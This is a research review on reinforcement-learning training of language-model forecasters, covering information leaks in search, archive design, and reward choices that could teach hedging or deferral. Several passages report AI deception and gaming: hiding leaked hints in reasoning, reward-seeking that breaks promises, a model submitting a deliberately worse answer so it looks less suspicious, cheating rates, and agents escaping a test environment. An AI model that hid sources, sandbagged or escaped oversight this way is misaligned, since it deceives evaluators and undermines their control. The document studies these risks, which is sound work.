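Suppose a model forecasts the Indian tariff question four times as of January 15, using a search tool that lets through some pages with later information. In two attempts, it searches for recent remarks by trade negotiators and finds only old news. In the other two, it searches for a timeline of the dispute and finds one updated in February. It forecasts 98% in those two attempts and earns the highest rewards, so GRPO makes everything the model wrote in them more likely, including the search query.

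After many such questions, the model might learn to use timelines, trackers and wikis more often, because people keep updating them. It could learn this without any concept of a leak, and its queries would look like ordinary research. Counting searches wouldn't reveal the change either. Afifi and colleagues' model made fewer searches after training, but that doesn't show whether the remaining searches were better at finding late pages.

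### The closest experiment

No known controlled experiment has compared forecasters trained with and without documents published after the forecast date, or tracked whether models changed their search queries because finding leaks was rewarded. In the closest comparison, by Chandak and colleagues, training on questions that often contained their own answers made Qwen3-8B worse at forecasting.

Shortcut learning, which Chandak and colleagues suspect, is only one possible reason. The model may also have become overconfident after seeing so many easy questions, or had less useful practice. The clean questions may have been better in other ways, because the step that removed leaks came after checks on whether the questions were valid. To find out whether training increased the use of leaks, they would have had to give both models new questions with leaks and compare the results.

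These leaks were also in the wording of the question. A late news article is harder to distinguish from legitimate evidence, so the result may not carry over to searches that return such articles.

Even an untrained model's score gets worse when the leaks disappear, so a trained model's decline on live questions would be suspicious only if it were larger. Suppose the untrained model's Brier score goes from 0.18 on a leaky backtest to 0.22 on live questions, while the trained model's goes from 0.14 to 0.21. The trained model's score worsens by 0.07 instead of 0.04, and the extra 0.03 would suggest that training had made it more dependent on leaks, provided the live questions were equally hard for both models. No comparison of this kind has come to light either.

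### When the reasoning and the forecast come apart

There is more evidence that training on forecasts can damage the reasoning that comes with them. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained models to estimate a team's chance of winning at a given point in an American football game. When the reward depended on who won, the models' calibration got worse and their reasoning became incoherent.

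The fix for calibration was to replace the result of each game with the share of past teams that had won from a similar position, which removes most of the luck from the reward. Two methods protected the reasoning. In one, the model gave a probability without reasoning first, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way became as well calibrated as the betting market. The other used a gradient mask, which lets training act directly only on the final forecast and not on the text before it. With the mask, the model kept producing reasoning that led to its forecast.

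The experiment shows that rewarding only the final number can lead a model to make forecasts that don't follow from the reasons it gives. However, the experiment didn't involve leaks, and incoherent reasoning is different from hiding a source.

The win-rate reward would also make leaks much less valuable. If teams in a similar position won 70% of the time, a model that had seen the final result and forecast 100% would be 30 points from the target, for a squared error of 0.09. But few news events have a long record of similar cases, and the reward would also discourage a model from using legitimate information about a particular game, such as an injury to the quarterback.

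*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar failure in a task where models compared research ideas. One model's reasoning became incoherent partway through reinforcement learning, and then the model stopped reasoning altogether. Models that had first learned from examples of reasoning stayed coherent under the same training algorithm.

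A gradient mask has its own risk. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of moral arguments, found that models' answers repeated less of their reasoning after training with a mask, and warns that masking may separate the stated justification from the verdict. If this happened in a forecaster, a leak could influence the probability while the reasoning still discussed ordinary evidence.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, looked for this kind of separation in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained on Chandak and colleagues' questions. They removed news articles from its prompts one at a time, which moved the forecast by more than five percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of those cases (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between repeated attempts.

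Some of these cases may be harmless, because when two articles support the same argument, removing one leaves it intact. But they probably aren't all noise, because the output of a small classifier that read the model's internal activity shifted in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of the 107 cases.

The model was much more open about using false articles. Sarfati and colleagues added one misleading article to each of 489 prompts. The model accepted and cited the article on 81% of the questions, and accepted it without mentioning it on only 12 questions (2.5%). They warn against comparing this figure directly with the 23%, because the denominators differ.

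These tests cover only the trained model, so they can't show whether training changed how much it relied on articles or how openly it cited them. They do show that it treats almost any plausible article as true, which is a bad trait in a forecaster exposed to leaks.

### Whether models mention the hints they use

Outside forecasting, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic studied disclosure in 2025 by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and checking whether models mentioned them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

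Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning made models use hints more, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Of the evidence here, this comes closest to showing that training can produce a model that uses an answer it shouldn't have while giving other reasons. But it shows only that training increased the use of hints without making models disclose them, not that it taught models to hide hints they would otherwise have mentioned.

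Young repeated the hint test on 12 later open-weight models and found that they acknowledged influential hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. These rates depend partly on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examines 10,506 cases in which the same 12 models followed misleading hints. In 11.8% of these cases, the models mentioned the hint in neither their reasoning nor their answer. Checking only the answer would have missed more than half of the hint's influence. Anyone auditing a forecaster for leaks should therefore read its full reasoning, not just the explanation that accompanies the probability.

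Misleading hints make it easy to see that a hint changed the answer, but a leaked outcome is usually correct. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, solving logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If forecasters behave similarly, Sarfati and colleagues' test with false articles overstates how open the model would be about a real leak. However, Cornish and Rogers' result comes from one model on one kind of puzzle.

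### Reward-seeking and cheating

A forecaster might also use leaks because it has learned to do whatever it believes earns a high score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other's these preferences were reversed.

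The models then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader.

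A forecaster with this tendency might use a late page even after developers told it not to, if it believed only the outcome counted. But Højmark and colleagues didn't test forecasting, and training on a few thousand forecasting questions may not have the same effect as o3's training.

They also cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. Similarly, a forecaster that read that an event had happened could report 85%, which would look much less suspicious than 100%. Its Brier penalty would be 0.0225, so it would still keep nearly 90% of the 0.21 improvement from using the leaked answer.

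Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries the agent should respect, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

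This shows that some current models cheat often and others rarely do. It can't show what forecasting training does, because it compares finished models that differ in many ways. It is also weak evidence about leaks in a prompt. Tao and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast from search results that leaked answers, and the leaks helped it greatly. But they had supplied those results, so the model didn't have to cheat to use them.

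Cheating rates are more relevant to agents that can look for answers themselves. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. An agent in a backtest with live web access may need only a search to find the answer.

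### A model that can't recognize a leak

Most use of leaked answers in forecasting may involve no concealment, because the model can't tell the leak from ordinary evidence. The page containing the leak may have no date or the wrong date, and Zhang and colleagues note that language models can't reliably judge whether their own knowledge comes from before or after a given date.

Developers don't always ask models to ignore leaked answers. Sarfati and colleagues reproduce prompts from Chandak and colleagues' dataset that include a warning that the question "might be from the past" and an instruction to maximize the model's score, but no rule against using later information. A model that finds the answer in such a prompt and reports it with high confidence is following its instructions.

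A model may also leave a leak out of its reasoning for reasons other than concealment. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up as the model reasons, without the model considering the hint explicitly. Sarfati and colleagues also found that a 32-billion-parameter version of their forecaster gave the same answer with and without reasoning on 67% of test questions, with almost the same confidence. If the forecast is largely settled before the reasoning starts, the reasoning may be a poor record of what influenced the forecast, whether or not there is a leak.

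Evidence of concealment would have to show that the model recognized the information as forbidden. For example, the model might note in its reasoning that an article was published too late to use, then attribute its forecast to something else in its final explanation.

### Testing with planted leaks

Researchers could settle much of this by planting leaks themselves. They would train two copies of a model on questions whose evidence they had already checked for leaks. For one copy, they would add a real article from after the forecast date to, say, one prompt in five. For the other, they would add an equally relevant article from before that date, so that both copies received the same amount of evidence.

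Researchers would then give new questions to both copies and to the untrained model, each with no added article, a true late article, or a false one reporting the wrong outcome. If the forecasts of the copy trained on leaks moved furthest towards the reported outcome with both true and false articles, it would have learned to rely on articles that announce an outcome. If it also did worst on the questions with no added article, this habit would have harmed its ordinary forecasting.

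Changing the date on the article could help test whether a model recognizes leaks. Researchers could instruct the model not to use later information and show it the same article with either its true date or a false early one. If the model relies on the article less when it sees the true date, it can recognize a leak. If it relies on the article equally in both cases, it either can't recognize the leak or ignores the instruction. Asking the model in a separate session whether the article is too late to use would help distinguish these two explanations.

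Researchers could test whether training teaches a model to search for leaked answers by adding pages published after the forecast date to a stored collection and recording the model's search queries as training proceeds. They would need to give every saved version of the model the same questions, since otherwise its queries might change only because the subjects did.

Measuring disclosure requires a larger test, because models may mention most leaks openly. Suppose an untrained model fails to mention 4% of the leaks that move its forecast, close to the 3.8% of responses in which Sarfati and colleagues' model silently accepted a false article. If training raised this rate to 10%, researchers would need about 280 influential leaks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Højmark and colleagues' method could then help explain the difference. One copy of the model would learn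 from invented documents that the grader checks only the outcome, and another would learn that the grader penalizes late information. If the first copy used more leaks under the same instructions, its beliefs about the reward would be part of the reason.

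## Training with dated archives, live questions and several forecast dates

Developers can prevent many leaks by replacing the live web with an archive of old pages, or by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. With either method, they can also ask about the same event on several dates to see how training changes early and late forecasts.

### Archives that stop at the forecast date

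A frozen archive is a collection of pages saved on known dates and never updated. The model can search only the pages saved up to the forecast date. If a publisher revised a timeline of the tariff dispute in February, a model forecasting as of January 15 would see only the earlier version.

The alternative is to keep live search and filter it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* uses four layers of protection, but a second language model still found later information in 1.5% of the search results that got through. If every result independently had that chance, a model that read 20 of them would see later information about 26% of the time. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would make the true rate lower.

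Forecast-Dojo, by Ye, Wang and colleagues, combines 1,568 resolved Polymarket events with 18.8 million news articles from March 2025 to May 2026. The articles come from Common Crawl, an organization that saves copies of web pages. On each forecast date, the model can search the articles, read them in full and run calculations before it gives its probabilities. Researchers can test a new model months later on the same questions with the same evidence.

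An archive's reliability depends on its dates. Ye, Wang and colleagues took 58.6% of the dates from the publication date in the page's data, 28.3% from its modification date, and only the remaining 13.1% from the day Common Crawl saved the page. A publication date can be too early for the saved text, because Common Crawl may have saved an article after the publisher updated it.

Ye, Wang and colleagues recognize this risk and also screen for leaks. For each event, they had Claude Opus 4.6 check the 15 highest-ranked articles from a set of searches, using a cutoff two days before the event closed, and they dropped the event if the articles revealed the outcome. A forecaster can still find articles outside those 15, especially if it does a lot of research. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, averaged 137 searches, page views and calculations per forecast.

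The date on which the archive saved the page is safer to use, because the saved text must have been public by then. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) uses this date for 17.4 million articles, whose stated publication dates ranged from 1995 to 2029. None of the 10,000 articles its searches retrieved came from after the cutoff. But an article saved a week after publication is missing for that week, even though a forecaster could have read it then.

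*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) also goes by the date a page was saved, and adds Wikipedia articles as they stood before the forecast date. Its search engine ranks pages using word statistics only from earlier documents, so hindsight can't affect the order. According to the paper, another benchmark, BTF-2, stores its pages but ranks them with live Google search.

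### How the choice of questions can reward hedging

An archive can support only questions that its pages cover. Ye, Wang and colleagues started with 13,920 candidate events for their test set and kept 230. Most of the others were too short or had too little trading. The last step, which checked for leaks and for enough evidence in the archive, removed 148 of the remaining 378. A model trained on well-covered questions could learn to answer as if useful evidence were always available, which might make it overconfident on live questions that few newspapers cover.

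Another of their filters rewards a model for hedging. They dropped events for which the market had priced the actual outcome as almost certain, because these seemed too easy. The threshold corresponds to a steady price of about 95%. Suppose 100 events trade steadily at 97%, and 97 of them happen. The filter removes all 97 but can keep the three that didn't happen. In the remaining data, events that looked almost certain fail to happen much more often than their prices imply, so a model earns more reward by being less confident than the evidence supports.

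The effect is probably limited to events that look nearly certain. This filter and a check that prices had moved enough together removed 188 of 1,965 training events. Nobody has measured whether the filter makes trained models more cautious. Developers could avoid the problem by filtering on the price at the forecast date, regardless of the outcome.

In *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) replayed Polymarket questions against an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from 20 forums. They used the archive to test models, not to train them. Every search and lookup checks when a post was written. Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models, and the best of them, Qwen3-32B, went from 0.234 to 0.179.

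These figures overstate how useful Reddit is for an ordinary question. Ye, Dineen and colleagues had a language model compare the posts with the known outcome and kept only questions for which the posts strongly supported that outcome. Training on such a set would reward a model for predicting whatever Reddit users seemed to expect.

Even on this favourable set, search reduced accuracy on entertainment questions. Most were about whether a song would top the Billboard chart, and nearly all of those resolved No. Models without search usually predicted No, while models with search often wrongly treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence. Across eight models, search caused a net loss of 31 correct answers on these questions.

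The Reddit archive may also contain a little hindsight. It includes only posts with at least three comments and a voting score of 5 or more. A post written just before the forecast date may have received some of those comments and votes after the event, and posts that turned out to be right may have attracted more. The selection of posts could therefore reflect the outcome, even though the posts were written before it.

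### What later evidence is worth in an archive

Forecast-Dojo asks every model about each event on the same dates, which makes it possible to measure how much later evidence helps. Ye, Wang and colleagues tested 12 models. The table shows their average Brier scores in the first and last third of each event's forecasts, on the scale that runs from 0 to 2:

| Forecaster | First third | Last third |
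|---|---|---|
| Models without research tools | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| Models with research tools | 0.670 | 0.606 |
| Models with research tools and notes from earlier dates | 0.671 | 0.612 |
| Market price | 0.597 | 0.438 |

Models without research tools stayed at about 0.769 on every date, so a later date didn't help by itself. The improvement came from new evidence. Models with tools improved by only 0.007 between the consecutive dates with the least new evidence, and by 0.071 between those with the most. Undetected leaks could account for some of the improvement, but market prices, which didn't depend on the archive, improved even more.

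A model that had to choose a single forecast date would therefore gain about 0.064 by choosing a late one. The models in this test could not choose their dates, so the figures indicate how much a model could gain by deferring but don't establish whether models defer.

In Hindcast, later evidence improved forecasts only slightly. Ye, Dineen and colleagues moved the evidence cutoff from a quarter of the way through each question's life to its end. The accuracy of Qwen3-8B with search rose only from 61.0% to 63.4%, and its Brier score stayed around 0.21. They conclude that a model needs only part of the discussion to get most of the benefit. The archive's end date may also explain the small gain. The archive ends on January 31, 2026, and half the questions closed at least 23 days after the last posts a model could read, so moving the cutoff later often added little or no evidence.

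An old archive weakens the incentive to wait, but only because it leaves out the news that would make waiting worthwhile. A model trained on it would also get little practice at updating its forecasts.

### Questions whose answers don't exist yet

In a live environment, a model forecasts events that haven't happened yet, so neither web pages nor the model's weights can contain the outcomes. Developers compute the reward once the outcomes are known.

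*FutureWorld* describes a system that does this every day. It collects upcoming events from 72 websites and uses templates to turn them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F on April 18. Language models filter out unsuitable questions, leaving about 2,000, and the system selects 500 of these on varied subjects. The model makes four attempts at each question and must search the web at least once per attempt. The next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, rewards each attempt with the negative of its Brier score, and updates the model with GRPO.

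The researchers trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days and saved a copy of each after every day. They then tested all the copies on the same 500 questions on the same day, so easier news can't explain any improvement between copies. Accuracy generally rose with each day of training, while Brier scores and calibration errors fell.

Some of this may come from learning how often such events happen. Only one temperature range can be right, so most questions about a particular range resolve No, and a model can improve its score by lowering all its probabilities. But the trained models also did better on multiple-choice and numerical questions, which lowering all probabilities wouldn't explain.

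A model may still be able to look up the answer to a live question if the matter was settled before the question was asked. *FutureWorld* also lets models read prediction markets, as other forecasting systems do. A market price isn't a leak, because it exists at the forecast date. But if copying the price earns a good score, training may teach the model to look for prices instead of weighing evidence. The paper leaves the effect of market prices to future work.

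Delayed rewards are a bigger obstacle for distant events. In this system, the rewards for Monday's forecasts arrive at 20:30 on Tuesday, half an hour after the model starts Tuesday's questions. Training on Monday's forecasts therefore changes the model once before the rewards for Tuesday's forecasts arrive. If questions took 90 days to resolve, a model updated daily would change about 90 times before the rewards arrived, and GRPO would reinforce or discourage text that the current model might no longer write.

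The researchers avoid this by asking only about the next day, so their results can't show whether training makes models hedge on distant events. The results also can't show whether training makes models defer commitment, because the model makes only one forecast per question, on a date it doesn't choose.

### Rewarding each date separately

In AlphaBet, Ye, Zhang and colleagues train a single model on several forecast dates per event. They use Forecast-Dojo's questions with an archive built the same way. Their model, GLM-4.5-Air, came out on July 28, 2025, before any of the training events had resolved, so its original training data couldn't have contained the outcomes. The training set has 1,028 events and 3,965 combinations of event and date, or nearly four dates per event.

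The schedule fixes the dates. In the main version, the model starts afresh on each one, searches the archive up to that day, and states its probabilities. Its reward for an event is the sum of the scores for the individual forecasts:

total reward = S(p₁, Y) + S(p₂, Y) + ... + S(p_T, Y)

Here p₁ to p_T are the forecasts on the T dates, Y is the outcome, and S is the negative of the Brier score. Ye, Zhang and colleagues also add a small penalty for bad formatting. They don't discount any of the scores, so a forecast made a month ahead counts as much as one made two days ahead.

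A single outcome can score all these forecasts even though the honest probability changes from date to date. If the evidence for the tariff deal supported 40% on January 10 and 70% on January 30, reporting the supported probability gave the best expected score on each date, and the forecasts can be scored without knowing what that probability was.

This reward gives the model no reason to understate its confidence on early dates. If the model says 50% when the evidence supports 70%, its expected score for that date gets worse, and no later score makes up for it. GRPO also compares only attempts at the same question on the same date, so early forecasts aren't penalized for being harder than late ones.

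### The information gap and the reporting gap

Ye, Zhang and colleagues' proof about the information gap and the reporting gap applies to this reward. For a given date, let q be the probability that the whole archive up to that date supports, h the probability that the material the model found supports, and p the probability it reports. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the model's average shortfall from an ideal forecaster on that date is

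shortfall = average of (q − h)² + average of (h − p)²

The first term is the information gap, and the second is the reporting gap. The full result sums the shortfalls over all the dates. It holds for any strictly proper score, with that score's own measure of distance in place of the squares.

Suppose the model finds some articles but misses a court filing. Given those articles, the filing is equally likely to move the probability to 80% or 50%, so the articles alone support 65%. The information gap, which better searching can reduce, is 0.15², or 0.0225. If the model then reports 60% instead of 65%, there is also a reporting gap of 0.05², or 0.0025, which honest reporting would remove.

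The proof compares the ideal forecast with h, then h with the reported forecast. It requires two conditions. First, the material the model finds, including any notes from earlier dates, must contain no information about the outcome beyond what the archive held by the forecast date. Second, the reported probability must contain no information about the outcome beyond that material, which rules out a model that remembers the answer.

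If a leak breaks either condition, the model can outperform the supposedly ideal forecaster, and it must find and use the leak to maximize its reward.

Using several dates per event can weaken the second condition. Suppose the model trains on the tariff question as of January 30 and later as of January 10. Its weights may retain some information about the outcome from the first reward. The test events were separate, so this can't have inflated the test scores, but it could make some of the training less useful.

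### Where several dates helped most

On Forecast-Dojo's test set of 230 events and 797 forecast dates, training reduced GLM-4.5-Air's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised its accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. The trained model's Brier score was about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6's (0.624) but much worse than the market price's (0.498). On 343 questions from another benchmark, FutureX, training reduced the Brier score from 0.612 to 0.528.

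Ye, Zhang and colleagues also trained a version with only one date for each of the 1,028 events, spread evenly over early, middle and late dates. It scored 0.668. The version with several dates did better at every distance from the event's close:

| Time to close | Improvement in Brier score from training on several dates |
|---|---|
| More than 14 days | 0.072 |
| 7 to 14 days | 0.051 |
| 3 to 7 days | 0.035 |
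| Less than 3 days | 0.017 |

Training on several dates improved the model's early forecasts most. If it had taught the model to give uninformative forecasts until it had better evidence, those early forecasts should have improved least or got worse. This counts against learned deferral under AlphaBet's reward and is consistent with the argument that the reward gives no incentive to wait.

It is weaker evidence about hedging. If the single-date model was overconfident about distant events, a more cautious model would have a better Brier score on them. The table doesn't show whether the improvement came from caution or from better-informed forecasts. Early forecasts also tend to be worse, so they have more room to improve.

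The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of seeing an event develop from the effect of having more tasks. Both versions had the same amount of training per step, but the multi-date version had 3,965 different tasks and the single-date version had 1,028, so the single-date version repeated each task more often. Training on one date for each of 3,965 different events would help separate the two effects.

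Most importantly, AlphaBet couldn't skip a date, so the results don't show how a model would behave if it could choose when to forecast. Researchers could test this by training two copies of the model that can decline to answer. They would leave skipped dates out of the first copy's average score, which rewards waiting, and give the second copy the worst score for each skipped date. If the first copy skipped more early dates on new events than the second, the reward would have taught it to defer.

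### Better searching or better use of evidence

To find out where the gains came from, Ye, Zhang and colleagues saved the articles that the untrained and trained models had found. They then gave each collection to several models that could not search. In the table, a lower Brier score is better:

| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles found by the untrained model | Articles found by AlphaBet |
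|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained as AlphaBet | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Every model did better with AlphaBet's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016, so training improved the search in a way that also helped models from other companies. But the larger gain came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities. With the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06, roughly four fifths of the total improvement from 0.702 to 0.628.

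The results without articles suggest that part of this gain was justified caution. The untrained model scored 0.801, worse than the 0.771 it would have scored by giving every possible outcome the same probability, so it was too confident in guesses it had little basis for. The trained model scored 0.765, about the same as equal probabilities would. Stating nearly equal probabilities without evidence isn't hedging as long as the model becomes more confident when it has evidence, and AlphaBet's score improved by more than 0.12 when it received articles.

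The experiment doesn't rule out that AlphaBet learned to find leaks. A page containing the answer would help every model that read it, just as better research would. A complete leak could improve a typical forecast's score by about 0.6, so new leaks on about 2% of the questions would be enough to produce the whole gain from better articles. Nothing suggests that this happened, and Forecast-Dojo's leak screen makes it less likely. Checking whether the articles that only AlphaBet found contain information from after the forecast date would show whether it did.

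### Notes that help only later

Ye, Zhang and colleagues also trained a version with a notebook. After each forecast, it wrote down its current probabilities, evidence and open questions, and it received these notes on the next date. This version scored 0.630 on Forecast-Dojo, against 0.626 without notes. The difference is too small to mean much, but the notebook didn't help.

They suggest that the reward may be responsible. Suppose the model notes on January 10 that a court will rule on tariffs on January 28. The note does nothing for the January 10 forecast but could improve the one on January 30. Training applies the January 30 score only to the text the model wrote on that date, so it never rewards the note. Untrained models also had mixed results in Forecast-Dojo, where notes improved the Brier scores of six models and worsened those of the other six, although they reduced the median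 research cost of the five proprietary models by 24%.

Crediting the notes for later scores would fix this without giving the model a reason to defer, provided every early forecast still counted in full. AlphaBet's format check also penalizes a notebook that doesn't match the forecast, which discourages the model from reporting 50% while recording a different belief for later use.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues also suggest letting the model divide a fixed research budget among the dates, which could reward deferral. Suppose a model has two dates and one search. Without searching, its honest forecast is 50%, for an expected penalty of 0.25. A search on the first date would move the forecast to 60% or 40% on both dates, with a penalty of 0.24 each time, or 0.48 in total. A search on the second date would leave the first forecast at 50% and move the second to 80% or 20%, for a total of 0.25 + 0.16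 = 0.41. The model does best by giving an uninformed forecast first and searching later, even though both dates count equally. AlphaBet currently gives each date a separate budget, which avoids this problem.

### When the number of dates depends on the outcome

Forecast-Dojo gives longer events more forecast dates. The number is about the square root of the days available, with a minimum of 3 and a maximum of 10. Ye, Wang and colleagues chose this rule so that long events wouldn't dominate the data. They count the days up to each market's recorded close. If the recorded close is the day trading stopped, rather than the original deadline, a question that resolves early has forecast dates that are closer together.

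For example, a deadline question that resolves Yes after 16 available days gets four dates. One that stays open for 64 days and resolves No gets eight, of which only two fall in the first 16 days. Early forecasts then count twice as much when the answer is Yes. If the honest early probability is 40% and every Yes comes after 16 days, the best forecast becomes

(0.4 × 2) ÷ (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1) = 57%

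This is the same flaw as averaging a score only until a question resolves, and it pushes early forecasts up rather than towards 50%. It wouldn't affect events with a fixed date, such as elections and sports matches. It would disappear if the number of dates were set from the original deadline and dates after resolution were given a score of zero.

The training and testing periods raise a similar problem. Every training event had to open and close between June 2025 and February 2026. If an early resolution counts as the close, a question with a deadline in May 2026 could enter the training set only by resolving Yes by February. Nobody has tested whether AlphaBet learned either pattern. A developer could check by comparing AlphaBet's early forecasts on deadline questions with how often those events happened.

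### Which designs remove which shortcuts

In the table, "derived" means the entry follows from the reward or the setup, "measured" means an experiment tested it, and "untested" means no known experiment has. The row on passed deadlines describes the filter Paleka and colleagues recommend. The last row describes the score used in FutureSim, the news simulation in which agents choose when to forecast.

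| Design | Hedging | Deferral | Exploiting when questions resolve | Using leaked information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper score on one fixed date, without dividing rewards by their spread | No incentive if outcomes are correct and fairly selected (derived); better calibration than with the division (measured) | Not possible (derived) | Pays if early Yes outcomes are overrepresented (derived) | Pays (derived) |
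| Only questions whose original deadline has passed | No protection (derived) | No protection (derived) | Removes the bias from missing No outcomes (derived); effect on trained models untested | No protection (derived) |
| Frozen archive dated by when pages were saved | Pays if developers drop confident forecasts that came true (derived) | Possible only if the model can choose its date (derived) | No protection (derived) | Keeps out later pages (derived); no late articles among 10,000 (measured); remembered outcomes remain |
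| Live next-day questions, as in *FutureWorld* | Calibration improved (measured); distant events untested | Not possible (derived) | Bias if missing answers are more often No (derived); size untested | No outcome to leak unless already settled (derived) |
| Several fixed dates with separate scores, as in AlphaBet | No incentive with fair selection (derived); calibration by distance untested | No incentive with separate research budgets (derived); early forecasts gained most (measured) | Pays if the number of dates depends on the outcome (derived); learning untested | Pays if the archive contains leaks (derived); learning untested |
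| Free choice of dates, with every open day counted | No incentive if the weights don't depend on the outcome (derived) | No incentive for a calibrated model (derived); effect of training untested | Pays if early resolution changes the weights (derived) | No protection (derived) |
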